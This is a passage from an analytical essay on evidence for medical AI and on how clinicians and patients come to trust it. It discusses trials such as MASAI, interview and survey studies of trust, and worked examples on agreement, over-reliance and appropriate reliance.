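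Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, though, not what users concluded from it or did next. Their study suggests that developers can recover much of the information patients leave out, but it does not show whether patients recognise the right answer when they see it. Its findings also depend on the 1,228 users who reported a diagnosis.

Another approach is to give the chatbot's findings to a doctor. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which a chatbot called AMIE interviewed people before urgent appointments at a Boston hospital. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance. Doctors who read the transcript before the visit found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the chatbot improved patients' care.

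Most other recent studies test systems without real users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gave 60 written cases to OpenAI's health chatbot, which rated 51.6% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave the same cases to six leading models in four formats, including messages written as a patient might write them, and argues that part of the measured failure comes from the test format. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) used a simulated patient for 60 difficult cases. Resident physicians diagnosed 48% of them and the models averaged 27%, although the physicians asked fewer questions. The models may be poor at interviewing patients, but given Bean and colleagues' results, performance with a simulated patient is weak evidence of performance with real ones.

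The closest thing to a repeat of the British trial is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It compares 6,360 members of the public, some using one of two DeepSeek models and others using a search engine. The registry lists it as completed, but its results do not appear to be public. We won't know whether the gap has narrowed until they are, or until somebody runs a similar trial with current models.

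### Doctors who use language models

In an early trial, access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although doctors should be able to use such a system better than patients can, since they know which symptoms matter and can judge a suggestion. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases and graded their reasoning. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

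The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved anything like a modern language model.

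Later trials have had mixed results, partly because they tested different ways of working. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 assess each case independently. The model then summarized where the two assessments agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way were clearly more accurate than those with conventional resources, whether they saw the model's assessment before or after giving their own.

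Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues reported a less encouraging trial, ALLIANCE, at the end of August 2026. They tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system with the European CE mark, on 82 physicians in Germany and Norway. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that the physicians diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease and that only about a quarter were specialists in the field. Those with the software averaged 94 seconds per case, against 206 for the others, but were no more accurate. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), both groups improved on their own first answers by about the same amount.

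| Trial | With the system | Without it | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, reasoning score | 76% | 74% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnostic score | 82% to 85% | 75% | 90% |
| ALLIANCE, first diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |

The last column shows that the two disappointing trials failed for different reasons. GPT-4 could have helped Goh's physicians, but they did not benefit from it. Prof. Valmed alone was no more accurate than physicians who looked things up, so it might not have helped much even if physicians had used it perfectly. Its CE mark gave them little reason to expect more help than that.

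ALLIANCE was also small. With about 120 answers in each group, chance alone could shift the difference in accuracy by around 12 percentage points either way, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm. Saving nearly two minutes per case is worthwhile if accuracy stays the same. But the physicians with the software rated their confidence at 57% on average and were right 33% of the time.

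Another rheumatology trial had the opposite result. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone. They also took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287. They may have spent the extra time questioning the model's answers, but the two trials differed in too many ways to be sure. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a pilot trial of trauma simulations, students were neither faster nor more accurate with a language model. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team that had the model chose a wrong answer.

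*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises pooled analyses from this year, in which clinicians using language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied widely between models and kinds of case, and trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. So a hospital has some reason to expect that a strong language model will help its doctors, but it cannot predict the size of the benefit from the model's own score.

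### Systems that beat doctors

The most impressive recent results come from studies that compare a system with doctors. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

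This comparison was fairer than Microsoft's first one. In 2025 King and Nori reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that an earlier version diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times as many as experienced physicians. But The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that those physicians worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The newer comparison allowed reference materials and added cases that generalists might see, which answers much of that criticism.

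Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published another such study in *Science* in April. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model often outperformed doctors, including on the records of real emergency patients.

There is no good reason to doubt that these systems are better than most doctors at diagnosing the cases they were given. But Microsoft did not test physicians using MAI-DxO, so its study does not show how many of the 83% a physician would get right with its help. She might reject a correct diagnosis because it is rare, as the physicians in Goh's study may have done. The comparison is more relevant to a hospital that wants the system to diagnose patients by itself. That hospital would still need to know how well the system diagnoses real patients, because the test used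 simulated cases and a real patient may forget to mention that a headache came on suddenly.

### The MASAI trial

Breast cancer screening provides much stronger evidence, from real patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system.

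Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist therefore looked at every mammogram, unlike in the X-ray example, where no radiologist reads the X-rays that the tool clears.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reported cancer detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported the women's outcomes over the next two years.

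| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms, as a share of women screened | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. But finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some of the cancers would never have caused harm, and the women who had them would have been treated unnecessarily. It is therefore important to also count interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next appointment and tend to be more dangerous. If screening with AI had missed more of the harmful cancers, interval cancers should have become more common.

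They did not. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% lower. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. If the true rates are 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need, in each group, about

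*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

women, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. That is more than half a million women per group.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening out of those found at screening plus interval cancers, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Because women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. Most of the extra cancers may be ones that standard reading would have found at the next screening, in which case AI led to earlier treatment. Some may be harmless, and finding those also raises sensitivity. Results from the next round of screening would help distinguish the two.

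### What a trial can justify

Health services have to decide whether to replace one way of reading mammograms with another, and MASAI is good evidence for that decision. Nobody had to explain how Transpara works or assume that radiologists would use it sensibly, because any misuse would have shown up in the results. London's comparison with drugs requires this kind of evidence.

The philosophers Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, welcome such trials but argue that they raise methodological problems. A trial tests a system, its users and a workflow together, so its result may not hold if any of these changes. Much of the work saved in MASAI came from having only one radiologist read mammograms that scored 9 or less. A clinic that let Transpara clear those mammograms without a radiologist could not rely on the trial's result, even if it used the same software.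 A country where one radiologist already reads each mammogram could not expect the same saving either. The result also depends on the radiologists, since less experienced ones might miss more cancers when they read alone.

How well people use a system may also change after a trial ends. Radiologists could learn where the system goes wrong and get better at correcting it, or they could lose practice at finding cancers unaided. A trial of a few months will miss both changes. Researchers also cannot hide the use of AI from radiologists, who may take more care than usual because they know someone is studying them.

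Updates are harder to deal with. Nearly five years passed between MASAI's first mammogram and its results on interval cancers, and a developer can release several versions in that time. If the trial were repeated for each version, the results would always be for an old product. A hospital could instead run the old and new versions on stored mammograms from the trial, using records of which women later developed cancer. If the new version gave high scores to the same cancers and to some that the old one missed, there would be good reason to think the benefit remained. This works best when an update does not change the display or the workflow. Stored images cannot show how radiologists would respond to a new kind of mistake. Stored conversations cannot be used in the same way to test a chatbot, because a patient's next message depends on what the new version asks.

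A trial also measures an average over many decisions. It can give a woman good reason to attend a screening programme that uses AI, since she depends on the programme as a whole. It gives her radiologist much less reason to believe a particular mark on an image, because most callbacks, like most of the X-ray tool's flags, were false alarms. The programme worked because radiologists and further tests identified the real cancers.

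## On what grounds do clinicians and patients come to trust medical AI?

A trial like MASAI can justify a radiologist's trust in an AI system only if she trusts the system because of the trial. Researchers have mostly used interviews and questionnaires to find out people's reasons for trust. People don't always know what influences them, so establishing how they behave with a system requires experiments. But interviews can reveal what people consider, including some things that no test of the system would cover.

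The grounds people mention for trusting medical AI play different roles. A count of an X-ray tool's errors on a hospital's own scans is evidence of how reliable the tool is. A colleague's recommendation is a substitute for such evidence, and is only as good as the colleague's basis for it. Other grounds are conditions for accepting a system and don't affect how reliable it is. For example, a radiologist might refuse to use an excellent tool because her insurance does not cover it.

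### Accuracy and local track records

Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, analysed interviews from 2021 with 14 physicians, six nurse coordinators and 18 patients. The interviewers asked about a program that would predict how long someone with advanced heart failure would survive after receiving an implanted heart pump. Physicians and patients talked about trust mainly in terms of accuracy. Some physicians would accept about 70%, and others wanted 90% or more. Some required higher accuracy for predictions that would help decide whether to implant a pump than for predictions about care afterwards.

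They also cared about the training data. One physician would accept only data on the current pump model. The same physician said that after the clinic changed how it managed patients, its one-year survival rose from 75% to over 90%, an improvement that data from other centres would not reflect. Another pointed out that a database of patients who received a pump can't show what happens to patients who don't get one. Both were asking, in effect, whether a test result would hold for their own patients.

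However, the program was still in early development, and 17 of the 18 patients already had a pump. People say they intend to match their trust to a system's performance, but Kostick-Quenet and colleagues call it an open question whether people would do so in practice.

Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, found a similar demand for local evidence when they interviewed 22 professionals at eight institutions. A cardiologist wanted proof that a system works safely "in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease specialist worried that a system trained on American prescribing data would recommend the wrong antibiotics, because drug resistance patterns differ in Jordan. Some participants had used AI or similar tools, but others were imagining future ones, and one general practitioner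 had never seen AI in a clinic.

The cardiologist's demand is reasonable, given how much the Epic Sepsis Model's performance varied between hospitals. A track record in one's own hospital is direct evidence of reliability, but only if someone establishes what the right answers were, which often doesn't happen in everyday use.

*I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* (Hallowell, Badger and colleagues, 2022) reports 20 interviews from 2019 about software that suggests rare diseases from photographs of patients' faces. Most of the interviewees belonged to a consortium that develops or supports the technology. One said that trust comes with experience, and gave the example of a stethoscope used for nearly 40 years. Users of the face software can often check a suggested diagnosis with a molecular test, so they can learn from experience when the software is wrong. A radiologist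 has no such check on the scans that the X-ray tool clears, however long they use it.

Another interviewee described running a new technology alongside the old one for a while before switching. A clinician in Wu, Vera and colleagues' *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care in South Carolina, likewise wanted to use an AI tool in parallel with normal practice before trusting it. Running both produces good evidence if someone checks which was right whenever they differ. Otherwise clinicians learn only how often the tool's output matches their own judgment.

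### Agreement with one's own judgement

Many clinicians treat such agreement as a reason for trust. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists tried a program that reads patients' questionnaires and predicts which of four treatments each patient should get, for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The researchers showed them four invented patients and gave them no data on the program's accuracy.

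The psychologists came to trust it anyway. One had seen nothing that conflicted with their own clinical judgement. Another said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that they and the system might both be wrong. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. Of the 57 clinicians they surveyed in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, 84% rated alignment with clinical judgement as important when introducing a system.

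A simple calculation shows how badly agreement can mislead. Suppose a clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *c* and a system does so with probability *s*. If neither one's mistakes make the other's more likely, they agree with probability

*cs* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*).

Now suppose that the clinician is right 80% of the time and compares three systems.

| System | Agrees with her | Is right |
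|---|---|---|
| Copies all her answers, including her errors | 100% | 80% |
| Makes its own errors, in 10% of cases | 74% | 90% |
| Never makes an error | 80% | 100% |

If she chooses the system that agrees with her most often, she will prefer the worst of the three. She will also lose trust in the second system when it disagrees with her, which happens in 26% of cases, even though it is right in 69% of those disagreements and she is right in 31%.

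The Danish program is worryingly close to the first row. Its developers trained it on data from 1,068 past patients, counting as correct whichever treatment the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for each one. On patients not used in training, its accuracy averaged 79% across the four treatments. That figure measures how well the program predicts the psychologists' choices, and is only weak evidence of whether patients got better. If the team tended to mistake social phobia for depression, the program would learn to do the same, and each psychologist would then see its output match their own judgment.

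One participant hoped that such a model might counter prejudice. Because it learned from many decisions, it could average out the quirks of individual psychologists, but it would probably reproduce any prejudice that most of them shared. The same participant was willing to trust the model as much as the existing screening system because both use the same data. This second view is more careful, because a program's imitation of current practice is at best a reason to think it is about as good as that practice.

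Agreement is still evidence that both are right if the system and the clinician make different mistakes. When the clinician in the table agrees with the second system, they are both right 97% of the time, compared with 80% for her alone. But she can't tell from the agreement whether she is using the second system or the first. To find out, she would need to know what the developers trained it on and how it performs on cases whose answers were established independently.

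The most useful evidence in the Danish study came from a case that the psychologists found hard. One invented patient feared bridges and heights but had low total scores on every questionnaire. The program recommended treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation showed that the patient had answered "yes" to having one. Several psychologists had overlooked this answer but could confirm it in the record. They learned more about the program from this case than they would have from agreeing with it on another obvious case of depression.

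Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias. Their participants may also have been unusually willing to trust AI, since four of the five already used generative AI in their private lives.

### Explanations

In Darla and colleagues' survey, 79% of clinicians agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The researchers take this gap of 32 percentage points to suggest that trust depends on transparency rather than on assumed reliability. The two figures can't support that conclusion, because the first item is about what increases trust and the second is about how reliable AI is. A clinician could sensibly agree with both, and neither answer would show whether transparency or reliability matters more to her. The other 53% also did not all consider AI unreliable, since the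 median answer on reliability was neutral.

People also mean different things when they ask for an explanation. The physicians and patients in Kostick-Quenet and colleagues' study wanted to know which factors mattered most to a prediction, but neither group felt a need to understand the calculations. They were much more interested in where the data came from. The researchers call this "source" explainability and distinguish it from "functional" explainability, the subject of most of the debate about black boxes. Information about where the data came from is useful evidence because it helps a physician judge whether a test result applies to her patients.

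Wu and colleagues asked 16 HIV clinicians, from physicians to social workers, to try a tool that predicts a patient's risk of treatment failure. Many looked first for the viral load and the count of CD4 cells, a kind of immune cell, because they always use these to judge how a patient is doing. They were less inclined to trust a prediction if the tool left out such familiar measures. Familiarity is a weak substitute for evidence of reliability, because a model can use all the right measures and weigh them badly, or predict well from something clinicians never look at.

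One clinician said they would open the explanation only if the prediction conflicted with their own feeling about the patient. This saves time and may catch some of the system's errors. But a clinician who did this with the first system in the table would never open an explanation, and would miss every error they shared with it. It would make sense to also check some cases where clinician and system agree.

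Other HIV clinicians wanted explanations they could act on. If a patient's risk came mostly from having no way to get to the clinic, they could arrange transport. Such explanations make a tool more useful, but they don't make its predictions more reliable, and a factor that matters to a prediction may not cause the treatment to fail.

The HIV study also shows that people can rate a system as trustworthy without evidence that its predictions are accurate. The tool was a static mock-up with three patients and no running model. The researchers had filled in the risk levels themselves and told the participants so. Participants still gave the statement "This system is trustworthy" an average of 3.88 out of 5. They had no record of right and wrong predictions to judge, so the rating must reflect other things, such as general optimism about AI or the display, which they found easy to use.

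### Endorsement

Physicians in the heart-pump study said they would look for validation studies in reputable journals and for approval from colleagues they respected. Patients said their medical team's endorsement would make them more likely to trust the program. A senior nurse in Jordan would trust a tool if the hospital vouched for it, and explained, "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm."

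The nurse is right about that, and most clinicians are in the same position. Endorsement lets them benefit from checks they could not carry out themselves, but it is only a substitute for those checks. If ten colleagues recommend a tool because they all read the same study, a clinician has only one study's worth of evidence. If they recommend it because it usually agrees with them, their endorsement has the same weaknesses as trust based on agreement, and the person who receives it can't see them. Whether trust that passes through institutions is justified also depends on other factors, including who is accountable for mistakes.

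Clinicians care who endorses a medical AI system. Many of Hallowell and colleagues' interviewees distrusted the motives of commercial developers, and one avoided working with companies so that families would not suspect a conflict of interest. *Doctors distrust tech companies to regulate clinical AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes a survey of 335 health professionals about language models. Of the respondents, 65% wanted professional medical associations to regulate the models, while 29% trusted technology companies to do so. Two-thirds had no confidence in existing oversight. The respondents came from a health-innovation mailing list and mostly worked in the north-eastern United States, so they may not be typical.

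Distrust of a company is a good reason to discount its own tests of its product, but a weaker reason to doubt the product once independent researchers have tested it.

### The power to override

Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts that recommended switching to a different intravenous fluid. In one version the clinician could accept or reject the change, while in the other the system had already made the change and the clinician could cancel it. Ten of the 11 preferred the first version. The psychologists in Denmark were willing to let the program send clear cases on to an interview, but not turn anyone away.

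Clinicians accept a system on the condition that they can override it. This is sensible if they can recognise the system's errors, but it does not make the system itself more reliable. If they cannot recognise the errors, overriding the system can cancel out its benefit. For example, if the clinician in the table overrides the second system whenever she disagrees with it, her decisions will be right 80% of the time, as they would be without it. Darla and colleagues also point out that the alerts clinicians prefer may not work best, because optional alerts are easy to ignore.

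The clinicians in their survey were more willing to trust AI when less was at stake: 75% said they would trust it for a stable patient on a ward, 47% for a patient who was getting worse, and 44% for one who was critically ill. The questions were not about any particular system, so these figures can't reflect a measured fall in accuracy. Clinicians may demand more when an error could kill, or they may suspect that AI does worse on complicated patients. A hospital could address that suspicion by testing the AI on critically ill patients, but a good average score across all patients would not help much.

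Eight of the 11 clinicians also preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Removing the label doesn't change whether the recommendation is correct, so this preference has nothing to do with reliability. These results are tentative, because the alerts in each pair differed in several ways at once. Several of the researchers were also running a trial of the tool the mock alerts were based on.

### Liability

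Almost everyone Abu Assab and colleagues interviewed worried about liability. A psychiatrist asked who would be responsible if a doctor followed a wrong recommendation and a patient came to harm, and said that Jordanian law did not settle the question. The cardiologist who wanted local proof worried that he would have to explain himself if he rejected a recommendation that turned out to be right, but would still be responsible if he followed one that turned out to be wrong. Many participants said they would stick to conventional practice until the rules were clear, whatever the AI recommended.

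A new law could change these clinicians' willingness to use a system without any change to the software. Their acceptance therefore depends on liability, and a better test result would not satisfy a clinician who refuses to use a tool for this reason. There is also a danger that clinicians might follow an AI tool more often, without any better reason to believe it, if their hospital promised to protect anyone who followed it.

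An intensive-care nurse said she could not easily challenge a doctor's order on the grounds that the AI might be wrong, because nurses "carry risk but not authority". A button that lets the doctor override the system would give her little protection.

### What patients and the public say

Surveys about medical AI give quite different results depending on the question. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about a quarter of respondents were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI, in a survey weighted to represent US adults that the medical AI network ARISE published in October. In January, 42% of 1,007 US adults told Ohio State University that they were open to AI as part of their care, according to Becker's *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* (2026). In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics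 Among Hospital Patients*, which covered more than 13,000 patients, 43.6% trusted AI to provide accurate information about their diagnosis. These figures are compatible, since someone can be open to AI without being comfortable with it, and hospital patients differ from the general public.

Many people who don't say they trust medical AI are undecided rather than distrustful, perhaps because they have never knowingly encountered it. Nearly a third of Handler and colleagues' respondents were neutral about their provider using AI, and 44% were neutral about doctors using it for second opinions. When asked whether they trusted AI more or less than clinicians for health information, 40.3% chose the midpoint.

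The review *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* notes that research on public trust is vague about whom or what the public is trusting. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, were more specific. They asked US adults whether they trusted their health system to use AI responsibly and to protect them from harm from AI. They also examined whether the answers were related to people's knowledge of AI and experiences of discrimination in health care. A patient whose hospital has treated her badly could reasonably answer "no" even if she thought its software was excellent, so evidence that the software is accurate would not and should not change her answer.

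Other answers may reflect a general attitude to new technology. *Healthcare exceptionalism in patient perspectives on AI* (2026) found that people's comfort with AI in health care was closer to their comfort with newer and riskier uses, such as self-driving cars, than to their comfort with familiar ones, such as fraud alerts. Someone who sees an X-ray tool the way they see self-driving cars may distrust it without knowing how well it reads X-rays.

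Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that US adults are unsure whether their providers use AI and want to be told if they do, which conflicts with the clinicians' preference for alerts that don't mention it. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, a survey of 313 patients in an urban health system for people with little money or insurance, 92% emphasised transparency and 82% oversight by clinicians. They also considered validation critical to trust. Of these three, only validation directly supplies evidence that a tool works. Oversight is a safeguard, and telling patients that a hospital uses AI lets them ask about the evidence but does not provide it.

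*AI and Patient Trust in Health Care* (Jackson, 2026) summarises a synthesis of interview studies in which patients also worried about privacy, unequal access and whether health systems would be accountable. Most of these worries concern institutions, so testing the model alone can't settle them.

Hallowell and colleagues' interviewees expected patients to trust an algorithm if their own doctor used it, but the sample included hardly anyone who could speak for patients. Patients in the heart-pump study valued their medical team's endorsement, but they also asked what information the program used and whether it applied to someone like them. Several objected that it could not account for a patient's determination to take medicines and eat well. That is a fair question about what the program measures, and a developer could investigate it. A few patients relied on faith or hope instead of statistics,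 and a validation study would make no difference to them.

### Stated trust and actual use

People's use of AI does not closely follow what they say about trusting it. In the Ohio State survey, openness to AI in one's own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. Yet Lindell (2026), in *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*, reports that 51% of the same respondents had used AI to help make important health decisions without consulting a medical professional.

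General use of chatbots has also grown. In June 2026, 51% of US adults answered yes when Pew Research Center asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. The older wording also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and stopped, which should have produced more yes answers, so the change in wording is unlikely to explain the rise.

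These people are not necessarily inconsistent. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash chooses when to use it and can ignore the answer, but she may not have that control over a tool her hospital uses. She may also use a chatbot because she can't get an appointment. Similarly, one of Hallowell and colleagues' interviewees said that people distrust Facebook but keep using it because they don't want to do without it. High use is therefore poor evidence that people trust a system, and even weaker evidence that the system deserves their trust.

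People who have used AI for their health say they trust it more. In Handler and colleagues' survey, 36.6% of these users put at least "a lot" of trust in AI to read scans and laboratory tests, compared with 10.4% of other respondents. The survey was done at a single time, so it can't show whether use increased trust or people who already trusted AI were more likely to use it. Education may also contribute to the difference, since 46.5% of college graduates had used AI for health care, but only 22.9% of people whose education ended with high school had.

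Even if use increases trust, that trust may depend little on how good the advice was. Many minor illnesses get better by themselves. A patient who asks a chatbot about a sore throat, follows its advice and recovers within a week will probably think well of the chatbot, but she would probably have recovered even if the advice had been useless.

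## Does evidence of performance make people's trust match the system's reliability?

Experiments can test whether people would trust a system less if it were worse. Researchers change how good the system is, or what people know about it, and see whether people rely on it differently. A survey can record that people who use medical AI trust it, but not whether their trust depends on how good it is.

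### Measuring trust and reliance

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire. Miller calls this perceived trust and distinguishes it from demonstrated trust, which people show by relying on a system when they could have done something else. In *Whether to trust*, Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish declared from demonstrated trust, and point out that questionnaires miss influences that people are unaware of or would rather not admit.

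How much people say they trust a system can differ a good deal from how often they accept its recommendations. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each, with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were correct, and the researchers had made the other 11 wrong on purpose. Participants rated their trust in the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, so they noticed something was wrong. They still accepted half of them, so the ratings alone would have made these clinicians seem much safer than they were.

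Other evidence on whether ratings predict behaviour is mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians' attitudes, including trust, consistently predicted whether they accepted AI recommendations. But in an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians who rated a system as more reliable did not follow it more closely than those who rated it lower.

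Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust. A radiologist who accepts the X-ray tool's answer may have reached the same answer herself. Miller therefore favours experiments in which people first get to know two systems of different quality and then, before seeing either system's answer, choose which one will do the next task. People may also accept advice on a screen without acting on it. Frame and colleagues built a system that recommends ways to sleep better, and they measure separately whether users choose a recommendation and whether they carry it out.

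To measure trust, an experiment must also give people something to lose. Jacovi and Miller argue that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Many experiments only just meet this requirement. Choudhury's participants, for example, won or lost points, which matters far less than missing a tumour.

Even a perfect measure of trust or reliance would not show that the trust is justified. For that, Jacovi and Miller propose a protocol with three steps:

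1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by damaging it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more users' trust changes when a system's reliability changes, the more of that trust was warranted. Suppose radiologists rate their trust in an X-ray tool 6 out of 7, and researchers then replace it with a less reliable version that misses a quarter of abnormal scans. If the radiologists still give it a 6 after working with it, their trust does not depend on how well the tool works.

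Frame and colleagues object that this is hard to do in real settings with proper controls. They also say it assumes trust changes gradually, when it may change in steps, and doesn't show whether trusting the system led to better results. The first objection is serious in medicine, because no hospital should secretly give doctors a worse tool for real patients. Researchers can use stored scans instead, but then less is at stake.

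People also can't adjust their trust in response to evidence they never receive. To find out whether an evaluation can justify trust, researchers would therefore have to show its results to the participants in an experiment. They could give one group a good system and another group a poor one, each with accurate test results, and then check whether the second group relied on its system less.

### A hundred cases

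Ferrario and colleagues, citing Schemmer and others (2023), call reliance appropriate when either someone who was wrong follows correct advice or someone who was right ignores wrong advice. Measuring appropriate reliance therefore takes separate counts for correct and wrong advice.

Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 scans, with advice from a system that is right 80% of the time. She rates her trust in each piece of advice out of 7, giving a 6 when she accepts it and a 1 when she rejects it. Some months later, the hospital changes the display, and she reads another 100 scans.

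| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 72 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Advice accepted overall | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Average trust rating | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Right answers | 84 | 68 |

With the new display, she accepts correct and wrong advice equally often, as if she were rejecting one recommendation in five at random. Her average trust has not changed, and it matches the system's reliability: she accepts 80% of the advice, and the system is right 80% of the time. But she would now do better to accept every recommendation, which would give her 80 right answers. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has the right overall level but has lost its resolution.

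If the system is right with probability *s*, and she accepts a share *a* of its correct advice and rejects a share *r* of its wrong advice, her share of right answers is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*r*.

This is higher than *s*, the share she would get by always accepting, only if

(1 − *s*)*r* > *s*(1 − *a*).

The number of errors she catches must exceed the number of correct answers she rejects. With the old display, she catches 12 errors and rejects 8 correct answers. If the system were right 99 times in 100, rejecting one correct answer would cancel the benefit of catching its only error. So people have to be more selective about overruling a system as it becomes more accurate.

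Choudhury's clinicians accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and rejected 50% of the wrong ones. That made 66% of their decisions right, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything and 52% if they had rejected everything. Their judgement clearly added something, even though they let through so many errors. (The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so these figures are approximate.)

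*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports a much better system. Clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. In 1,300 assessments they disagreed with the AI 499 times. In 395 of those cases (79%) they switched to its diagnosis, which was right in all but 16. When they did not switch, their final answer was right only 33 times out of 104. So where they disagreed with the AI, they accepted at least 84% of its correct advice and rejected at least 67% of its wrong advice.

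Overall, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's advice and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's before the clinician changed it, so most of these new errors did not come from following bad advice.

Accepting most of the tool's advice was sensible in the ear study, but it would have been a serious mistake with Choudhury's system, which was wrong more often than right. A hospital that knows only how often its staff accept a tool's advice can't tell whether that rate is sensible or harmful.

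### Stated accuracy

The simplest way to give people evidence of performance is to tell them how accurate a system is. In several studies, including one by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), people trusted a model more if they saw a high accuracy figure. More trust is an improvement only if people had too little before, or if they direct it at cases where the model is reliable.

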